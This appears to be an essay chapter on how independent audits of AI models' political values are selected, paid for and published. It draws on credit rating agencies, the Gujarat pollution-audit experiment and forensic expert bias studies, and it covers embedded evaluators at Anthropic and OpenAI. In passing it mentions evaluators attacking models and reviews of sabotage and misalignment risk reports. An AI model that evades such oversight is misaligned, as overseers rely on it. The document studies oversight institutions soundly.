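Even if both camps approve every item in the abortion test and both panels score the answers, the developer may still pick the auditor, pay for the audit and decide whether to publish the results. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading AI companies already largely control these choices.

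Audits of AI values are too new to show how much paying and choosing the auditor distorts the results. Credit rating agencies have worked on similar terms for half a century, and two experiments measured the effect directly, one with pollution auditors in India and one with forensic psychologists in the United States.

### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on whether a borrower will repay. Companies and governments borrow by selling bonds, and agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade those bonds. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest, to D, for a borrower that has missed a payment. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative".

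At first, the investors who relied on credit ratings paid for them. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) traces the business to 1909, when John Moody published and sold investors a manual of ratings on American railroad bonds. The firms that became S&P and Fitch copied this investor-pays model. Investors who found the ratings useless could stop buying the manual.

Two changes weakened that discipline. In 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. Regulators of insurers and pension funds later wrote ratings into their own rules, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category of recognised agencies, with Moody's, S&P and Fitch as its first members. Many borrowers then needed a rating from one of these firms, even if no one thought much of it.

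The other change came in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the agencies started charging the issuers, the borrowers who sell the bonds, and gave the ratings to the public for free. White thinks photocopiers were one likely reason, since investors could now share a manual instead of each buying one. Another was that issuers had come to need ratings and would pay for them. In 1968 a reporter asked an S&P vice-president whether this issuer-pays arrangement might create a conflict of interest, and he said it would not.

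For about thirty years he seemed to be right. White knows of no noticeable case from the 1980s or 1990s in which an agency gave in to an issuer, and the agencies were known for being tough. Their reputation suffered in 2001 because they had rated the energy company Enron investment grade until five days before it went bankrupt, and their failure on mortgage securities was far worse.

A mortgage security is a bond backed by the payments on hundreds or thousands of home loans. Banks usually cut each pool of loans into slices, with the lowest slices taking the first losses so that the top ones could earn an AAA rating. Unlike government-backed issuers, private banks usually didn't guarantee their securities, and no investor could check thousands of homeowners, so sales depended on the ratings. US house prices rose by about 125% between 1997 and 2006, and many people in the market seemed to believe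 they could only go up. Then prices fell. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

There are good reasons to suspect that payment influenced credit ratings. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro note in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010) that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In an SEC sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business, so an agency that offended one of them risked losing a lot of business. An analyst at one agency wrote in a 2007 email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The economists Griffin and Tang found that agencies often adjusted the output of their risk models, usually upwards, before settling on a rating.

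But honest error also explains some of the failure. S&P's president told Congress that the firm's historical data and assumptions had led it to badly underestimate what happened. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends the issuer-pays model partly because even among mortgage securities, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over the following ten years. This counts in the agencies' favour, since they ranked the securities roughly in order of risk, but a bank that bought an AAA security because regulators treated it as safe also needed the risk of default to be as low as the rating implied.

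The timing is also hard to explain by the payment model alone. Issuers had been paying for credit ratings since the 1970s, but the worst ratings inflation came thirty years later.

### Shopping among honest raters

Skreta and Veldkamp explain the delay by arguing that the products the agencies rated became more complex. They assume that every agency gives an unbiased estimate, but that the issuer can collect several and publish the one it likes best. The issuer gains little by shopping around for a simple product, because the estimates nearly coincide. As products become more complex, the estimates spread out, and the most favorable one can be far too high.

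The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose a model's true fairness score is 65 out of 100, on a scale everyone accepts. Its developer hires several honest auditors and publishes only the highest score. The auditors' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of their scores fall between 55 and 75.

| Audits bought | Average published score | Chance of reaching a pass mark of 70 |
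|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 31% |
| 2 | 70.6 | 52% |
| 3 | 73.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 76.6 | 84% |
| 10 | 80.4 | 98% |

Publishing only the best of three audits raises the score by about 8.5 points on average, and publishing the best of five raises it by about 11.6. Every auditor was honest and careful, and a line-by-line review of the published audit would find nothing wrong with it.

When a developer buys three audits and publishes only the best, the expected gain in its score is proportional to the spread of the auditors' errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain is about 1.7 points, and if it is 20, about 17. The gain is smaller when auditors share mistakes, because their scores differ less. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is about 6 points. A reader who knew about all three audits could subtract the expected gain,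 but the developer has no reason to mention the other two.

Auditors' results on value questions are likely to vary widely, and much of that variation isn't error. In Vetto's election test, for example, Grok 4.3's pass rate depended heavily on which AI judge scored it. A developer that knew this could go straight to the auditor whose standard suited its model, instead of buying several audits and hoping for a lucky result. Two rivals could each publish an honest audit in which their own model came first.

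Bolton and colleagues add the possibility that agencies may inflate their ratings. In their model, an agency posts its fee, examines the product and shows its report to the issuer, who pays only if it wants the report published. Sophisticated investors allow for this, while "trusting" ones take any published rating at face value. The agency weighs the fee against the damage to its reputation if a product it praised later defaults. It is more likely to inflate a rating when there are many trusting investors, when a default is unlikely to expose it, or when the issuer brings it a lot of business. The first two conditions tend to hold together in a boom, which offers another explanation for the timing.

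A second rating agency can make things worse. Suppose an honest agency recognises a bad product 80% of the time. With one agency, 20% of bad products get a good report. With two independent agencies, 36% get at least one, and the issuer can withhold any bad report. Investors would learn more from two reports than from one, but only if they saw both. Bolton and colleagues found that a monopoly was more efficient than two competing agencies over a broad range of assumptions. They also cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as Fitch became a stronger competitor.

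White, by contrast, wants more competition. He argues that regulators should rely less on ratings, so that smaller firms with new methods could win investors over. But he has in mind raters competing for investors' trust, while in the model they compete for issuers' business, so the two positions are closer than they look. Whether having many AI auditors would improve matters probably also depends on whose approval they compete for.

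### The Gujarat experiment

So many things went wrong with mortgage ratings that the effect of who paid is hard to isolate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that comes much closer to isolating it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

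The High Court of Gujarat set up this scheme in 1996 with several safeguards. Audit teams must be recertified every two years and may audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

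The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years from 2009. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the factory.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
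- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers sent the colleges to some of the factories still under the old system, without warning those factories' auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory as compliant.

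Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement. The new system didn't end false reporting, though. Its auditors still put 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of factories.

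About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished factories. It mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for those far above the limits, so moderately dirty factories had little to fear from an honest report.

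The pollution result is less robust than the reporting result. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine, because the same factories had a record of violations.

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every factory in the new system got all three. There is some evidence that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect. When it began a year later, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time.

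Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the Gujarat reform would work well alone. Auditors who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money without doing better audits. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business despite back-checks, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. The experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show that central payment works by itself. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

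### Experts who thought opposite sides had hired them

Gujarat's auditors had an obvious financial reason to please the factories. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested for bias when both sides pay the same fee.

According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two common tools for assessing offenders if they would come back to score case files at $100 each. One tool, the PCL-R, measures psychopathy and requires a good deal of judgment. The other, the Static-99, estimates the risk that a sexual offender will reoffend and is more standardised. When 108 experts returned, a lawyer spent about 15 minutes telling each of them about the case. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. All of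 them then scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the case was a sham.

Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average for all three offenders. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. Scores on the Static-99 shifted in the same direction, but by less.

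The experts' experience and specialty did not predict who would be biased. When the researchers later sent the experts their scores, most thought other people were the problem. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. So an auditor's sincere belief that they are independent is poor evidence that they are.

Because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, the difference can't come from lawyers picking sympathetic people. In real cases, lawyers can do that as well. Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. A developer could benefit in the same way, without applying any pressure, by hiring an auditor whose published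 views already suited it.

Later studies have not always found the effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Participants believed they were working for the defence, for the accuser's side or for the court. Their final ratings of the accuser's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the accuser than those on the accuser's side did. Half the participants used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with several rival explanations in a grid, but this made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, a letter from the hiring side was enough to bias people, and asking them to consider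 evidence for both sides did not reduce the bias. In another, such letters did not produce the bias.

The bias is probably real, and larger where scoring leaves more room for judgment. Counting how often a chatbot refuses takes as little judgment as scoring the Static-99, or less. Deciding whether an essay against abortion is as warm as the essay for it is much more like scoring the PCL-R. For those items, reminding scorers to be fair probably won't do much. Hiding the client's name from them looks more promising, and it is much easier with chatbot essays than in a court case, where the expert usually meets the lawyer.

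### What the rating reforms achieved

Credit rating reforms have mostly left issuers choosing and paying their raters. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any market, that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

In an early attempt at reform, the three big agencies agreed in 2008 with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay upfront, whatever rating the agency proposed. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating but doesn't stop shopping, because the issuer can still hide ratings it dislikes. They would therefore also require automatic disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. They add that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into getting the rating right, so somebody would have to oversee its methods. The agreement was barely tested,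 because the market for new private mortgage securities had collapsed.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was much broader. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) lists the Act's main measures on ratings: more SEC supervision, internal controls, rules on conflicts of interest, published statistics on how ratings had performed, and an easier route for investors to sue for fraud, though this last measure had limited effect in practice. The Act also required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their own rules, much as White recommends.

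Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd-Frank and found no improvement in accuracy. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, which suggests that they were protecting themselves. An AI auditor that feared punishment for being too lenient could similarly over-report bias. The study is weaker evidence about mortgage securities, where the worst ratings inflation had occurred, because it examined corporate bonds.

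Congress came close to trying something like the Gujarat system. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. The amendment would have had a board overseen by the SEC choose which agency gave each new structured product, such as a mortgage security, its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought more ratings elsewhere. The final law replaced this with a study. The SEC published the study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never set up the board, so there is no direct evidence on assigned credit ratings, and Gujarat is the nearest substitute. Opponents worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. The back-checks in Gujarat addressed that problem, but the amendment could not have copied them exactly, because nobody can re-measure a bond's risk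 of default ten days later.

Another SEC reform, rule 17g-5, was meant to expose bad ratings by sharing information. Since 2010, the arranger of a structured product has had to give other recognised agencies access to the data it gives the agency it hires. An agency that lost the contract could then publish its own rating and embarrass the winner. Such unsolicited ratings have been rare, which isn't surprising, since the work is expensive and unpaid and risks annoying a potential client. Sharing data seems to help only if someone has a reason to use it. Academics and journalists might have a reason to check chatbot audits, and rerunning one costs far less than analysing thousands of mortgages.

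A 2013 European Union regulation required issuers to change credit rating agencies periodically, but only for resecuritisations, which are securities built from other securities. These became rare after the financial crisis, and the EU has banned most new ones since 2019, so the rule has rarely applied. The old audit system in Gujarat is more informative. It limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a factory, and false reports were still common. Rotation can stop an auditor from growing too close to one client, but when clients choose the replacement, an auditor still gains from being known as lenient.

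The obvious alternative is to go back to charging investors, and there is fairly good evidence that this reduces bias. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

But investor-paid agencies have struggled to stay in business. White (2009) told the Senate that three small US agencies used the investor-pays model. By 2013, according to White, Egan-Jones was the only one of ten recognised agencies that charged only investors, while the new owners of two others were moving towards charging issuers. Once a rating is public, investors can use it without paying. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that investor-pays is efficient if it overcomes this free-riding,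 and otherwise produces too little information.

Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. Recent worries about ratings concern private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds and other lenders outside the public bond market. US life insurers have bought a lot of this debt, and they need less capital to back a loan with a better rating. The borrower, the fund and the insurer may all prefer a generous rating. Many of these ratings appear only in a private letter, so outsiders can't compare them with anything, and it is hard to say how inflated they are. Since 2026, analysts at the national association of US insurance regulators have been able to challenge ratings that look several notches too high. This is one of the few reforms to include something like a back-check, but it is too recent to judge.

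### What carries over to audits of values

Anyone can eventually compare a few hundred bond ratings with the defaults, and the check in Gujarat took about ten days, but value audits, like ESG ratings, never get such a check.

This makes reputation as weak a safeguard for auditing firms as it is for Forum AI's experts, and Langenbucher notes that it can even be rational for a firm to advertise itself as accommodating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, only the loss an agency suffers when a product it praised defaults keeps it from inflating its ratings. With that loss near zero, the agency would inflate them freely as long as some readers trusted it. Many people who see that a chatbot scored 99% for even-handedness will probably accept the figure without question.

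Back-checks would partly work for AI audits. A second team can confirm that the auditor ran every prompt on the stated version of the model, reported all the runs and counted the refusals correctly. This would catch an auditor who invented results, as some Gujarat auditors seem to have invented readings, but not one who chose a convenient definition of fairness and applied it carefully.

The accuracy bonus is more dangerous. In Gujarat, an auditor who matched the back-check had reported the pollution correctly. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second opinion about whether an essay was fair, the auditor would learn to imitate the second scorer's politics. A bonus therefore makes sense only for the counts and the factual items.

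Random assignment and compulsory disclosure carry over best, because neither requires agreement on the correct answers. If the developer can't choose the auditor, it can't choose a favourable standard, and if every completed audit must be published, it can't commission several and publish only the best. Random assignment doesn't help, though, if all the auditors in the pool lean the same way. Bolton and colleagues concede that disclosure of ratings reveals those an issuer asked for, but not those it avoided because it could guess the result. AI developers can guess very well, because they can run an auditor's public prompts on their own model in an afternoon and approach the firm only if they like the score.

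The direction of the bias is also less predictable than with bonds. An issuer always wants a higher rating, but somebody who pays for an audit of a chatbot may want it to fail, such as a rival company or a campaign group that has already called the model "woke" or right-wing. The nearest equivalent of investor-pays would be an auditor funded by public subscriptions or donations. That auditor would have a commercial reason to keep finding left-wing bias if most of its subscribers were conservatives, or right-wing bias if most were progressives. The forensic experiment is a better guide here than the history of ratings because it had experts on two opposing sides.

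The study is also encouraging because Murrie and colleagues detected bias even though nobody knew the offenders' correct psychopathy scores. They only had to show that the scores depended on who seemed to be paying, which should make no difference whatever the correct scores are. Researchers could test value auditors the same way by giving many of them the same chatbot answers and telling a random half that the developer had hired them and the rest that a critic had.

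If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment would need about 175 auditors in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a 3-point bias, and about 25 in each group to detect an 8-point bias. Such an experiment could measure how much the client's identity changed the average score, and a regulator could use it to test whether hiding the client's name removed the difference. It could not show which scores were fair or prove that any particular auditor was biased.

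## Paying AI auditors and letting them publish

In September 2026 Anthropic hired Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to supply embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working in an AI company with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Their work includes testing safeguards and attacking models to find weaknesses. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, so the figure is not simply a fee.

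Faculty works on safety, and its staff will probably never read a pair of essays on abortion. But outside auditors of a chatbot's politics also need someone to choose them, pay them, give them access and allow them to publish, and AI companies are now working out how to do this.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so each company is a customer of the other. A harsh report could cost both companies more than the evaluation contract.

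Accenture's size offers some protection. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal parts over the five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people who write the reports may depend on a client even if their parent company doesn't. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, which was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of the Houston office that approved its accounts.

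Anthropic's other main evaluator is METR, a non-profit research organisation. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it makes significant use of their models for free.

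OpenAI made a similar commitment in September. According to Kalkar and colleagues, both companies promised to embed evaluators with employee-like privileges and let them see models before release. OpenAI also plans to let outside groups test models during training.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | About what an employee sees, including models in training | Anthropic signs off reports by firms new to the work, which presumably include Faculty |
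| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR free to decline | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies tokens, laptops and desks | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not announced, though OpenAI has paid for outside testing before | Models during training and before release | The evaluators, after OpenAI removes secret details |

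Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord gives such audits government backing. But as Anthropic describes it, the pledge lets companies pick their partners and doesn't specify who pays, what evaluators may see or who may publish, so a company could meet it with a brief audit by a timid firm.

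### The dispute over publication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

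The sources are anonymous, and people negotiating may not describe the other side fairly. But the companies' replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic told Reuters that it reviews and approves reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. It said the evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. OpenAI denied seeking a right to sign off entire reports. Its normal practice, it told Reuters, is to take out confidential material and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

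Anthropic's account of its established partners is a little generous. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. To its credit, Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. But an unused veto can still shape a review, because evaluators who expect an objection may leave a sentence out of the first draft. There is no sign that METR did this, but counting redactions couldn't reveal it.

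Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article for a Ukrainian news site, quotes the terms at some length. Anthropic gave up its veto. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

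### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Anthropic justifies redaction by saying that some of what evaluators see would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information on computing power and training. Evaluators can look at this material on the public's behalf and publish their reasoning about the risks. Reuters' sources said the companies also fear that embedded staff will carry secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable, and evaluators have some interest in easing it, since a company that expects leaks will show them less.

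One of METR's earlier reviews supports the companies. In March, METR (2026) publicly commented on each of the five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR noted that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It judged that disclosing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

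By November, much more was being withheld from readers. METR had been studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. The evaluators held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

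Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The terms may differ because METR had begun the work in August. Readers should still rely on the terms printed on the assessment rather than those in the announcement.

METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions, even unwelcome ones. Anthropic held that its models as of mid-July had not crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but called it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic let METR publish the disagreement, but readers could not see enough of the evidence to judge who was right.

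In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to this kind of arrangement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is so young that evaluators have no settled methods for checking a company's claims, and that the field can't develop safety standards from judgments outsiders can't inspect. Trusting an evaluator's word makes more sense in a mature field, where everyone knows what a competent test looks like.

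The objection is stronger for contested value questions. Suppose METR's counterpart in politics reported, without disclosing its reasons, that a chatbot was unfair to opponents of abortion. The chatbot's critics would believe the finding, and its defenders would say that the auditor had a different idea of fairness. Both sides would need to read the essays to make progress.

Political audits should need much less secrecy. A rival could collect the prompts, answers and scores by using the chatbot, so a developer has little reason to redact them. Disclosure is harder when an evaluator looks for causes. For example, an evaluator might find an internal guide telling the people who rate training answers to prefer essays that stress the medical dangers of an abortion ban. That guide would be the most important finding in the audit, but it would also be training information. A person with knowledge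 of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that safety work has the same overlap, because the facts that bear on a model's risk can be the ones a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

A sensible contract for a political audit would therefore bar the developer from redacting anything an ordinary user could reproduce. For internal documents, a referee whom neither side can dismiss could read the disputed passage and decide whether a summary would be enough. METR's right to call a redaction unjustified is a weaker protection, because it warns readers but leaves the passage hidden.

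Two other safeguards discussed in the talks could protect secrets but weaken auditors. One would have company employees observe embedded teams. The company would then learn which lines of inquiry an evaluator was following, and staff might say less with a colleague in the room. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks but make an evaluator more dependent on a single company. It would also prevent the same team from comparing several models from the inside, and comparison between models is often the most useful part of a political audit.

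### Where the money could come from

Direct payment is quick, and it makes the people who benefit from selling a model pay for checking it. But the previous section described the effects of this arrangement in credit ratings and in Gujarat's pollution audits. Anthropic seems to accept the problem, since it says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's policy proposal goes further and would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop "evaluator shopping". But hiring someone normally creates a financial tie, so the proposal makes sense only if developers pay evaluators through an intermediary.

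METR shows that philanthropy can pay for serious work. Its donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and it refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. With so many donors, no single one can easily dictate a finding. But donors can lose interest, and few organisations could raise enough to examine every important model each time a developer updates it. A company also controls auditors' access, no matter who pays them. If Anthropic took back the laptops, METR would lose its access to Anthropic even though its funding hadn't changed.

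Governments can fund auditors for longer and can require companies to give them access. METR already receives some public money, from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office. On political questions, though, a government grant may be the least comfortable source of funding, because ministers have a direct interest in what chatbots tell voters. In April 2025, after a change of administration, the US National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of research grants, many of them on misinformation. An auditor on a yearly grant would have seen that its own funding could be cut too.

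Meta created its Oversight Board to rule on disputes over which posts the company should remove, and protects it by funding it through an irrevocable trust. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million, which it could not take back and expected to last about six years. It promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees pay the Board's members and may not dismiss them for how they decide cases.

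The Board has been willing to criticise its funder publicly. In April 2025 it said Meta had announced major changes to its content rules too hastily. But Facebook chose the first trustees and the Board's first co-chairs, and helped the co-chairs pick the other members. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its wider recommendations. Meta cannot take back money already in the trust, but as the balance falls, the Board depends more on Meta's willingness to add to it. Its members therefore have less freedom as the time since the last payment grows.

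A larger trust could remove that dependence. If an auditor costs $20 million a year and the trust earns 4% above inflation, a little over $100 million would fund the auditor for six years, and $500 million would fund it indefinitely. On the same assumptions, the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years could permanently fund about $40 million of auditing a year. Few companies would give so much to people they could never dismiss. The public might also object, because a permanent endowment would protect even an auditor who had become lazy or biased.

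Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund meant to make auditors financially independent without burdening taxpayers. The audited companies pay in, and an administrator separate from them manages the money. A committee assigns a qualified auditor to each job, so the company doesn't choose its own. The auditor is paid at agreed milestones, and part of the fund goes into a protected reserve.

Assigning auditors to companies stops a company from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work. Paying auditors at milestones gives them income during a long dispute, so they don't have to wait for a client to accept the final report. For an audit of a chatbot's answers on abortion, the milestones could be registering the scoring plan, completing the model runs and publishing the results. None of these depends on whether the chatbot passed. But a company could make its auditor miss a milestone by delaying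 access, so the administrator would need to be able to pay the auditor for the lost time.

The reserve protects the fund better when more companies pay and their contributions are more even. Suppose the fund collects $100 million a year from eight developers in proportion to revenue, with $35 million from each of the two largest and $5 million from each of the others. If one of the two largest stopped paying, the fund would lose 35% of its income, and a reserve of $70 million would cover the gap for two years. With equal contributions of $12.5 million, the same reserve would cover one company's refusal for more than five years, but the smaller developers would rightly object to paying as much as the largest. A legal duty to pay would protect the fund's income better than either formula.

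Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank can't remove them. US bank regulation also offers a precedent for pooled funding, since some regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise. Before the financial crisis, however, a bank could change regulators by changing its type of charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency this way for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was reputed to be more lenient. Washington Mutual, whose failure in 2008 was the largest in US banking history, supplied between 12% and 15% of the thrift office's revenue. Congress later abolished the office. A pooled fund for AI auditors would fail in the same way if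 developers could choose which pool to join.

Interested groups would also have reason to capture the committee that assigns auditors. The committee could judge auditors largely by their technical skill on safety questions, but on abortion it would have to decide what counts as a qualified auditor. A committee with one political outlook could then assign only people who shared it, without changing how auditors are paid.

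### Influence without a fee

A funder can influence an audit before it starts by choosing which questions to pay for. METR describes its purpose as understanding whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, and several of its donors give money because they fear that outcome. Even if they don't ask for any particular result, an organisation with these donors will study loss of control before it studies essays about abortion, and a researcher who thinks political bias matters more will probably work elsewhere.

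Such donors could also influence findings, since an evaluator who kept reporting that the danger was small might find it harder to raise money. METR's recent work gives some evidence against this. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, a finding unlikely to alarm donors into giving.

Donors can have mixed interests too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who worries about AI catastrophe. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. His fears might lead him to favour a severe assessment of Anthropic and his investment a mild one, so knowing that he is the donor doesn't tell a reader which way any influence would run. The likely bias of a conservative or progressive foundation that paid for a test of chatbots on abortion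 would be easier to guess, but either foundation could influence the test just as quietly by leaving out topics.

A sponsor can also acquire rights over the test itself. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. Most people learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

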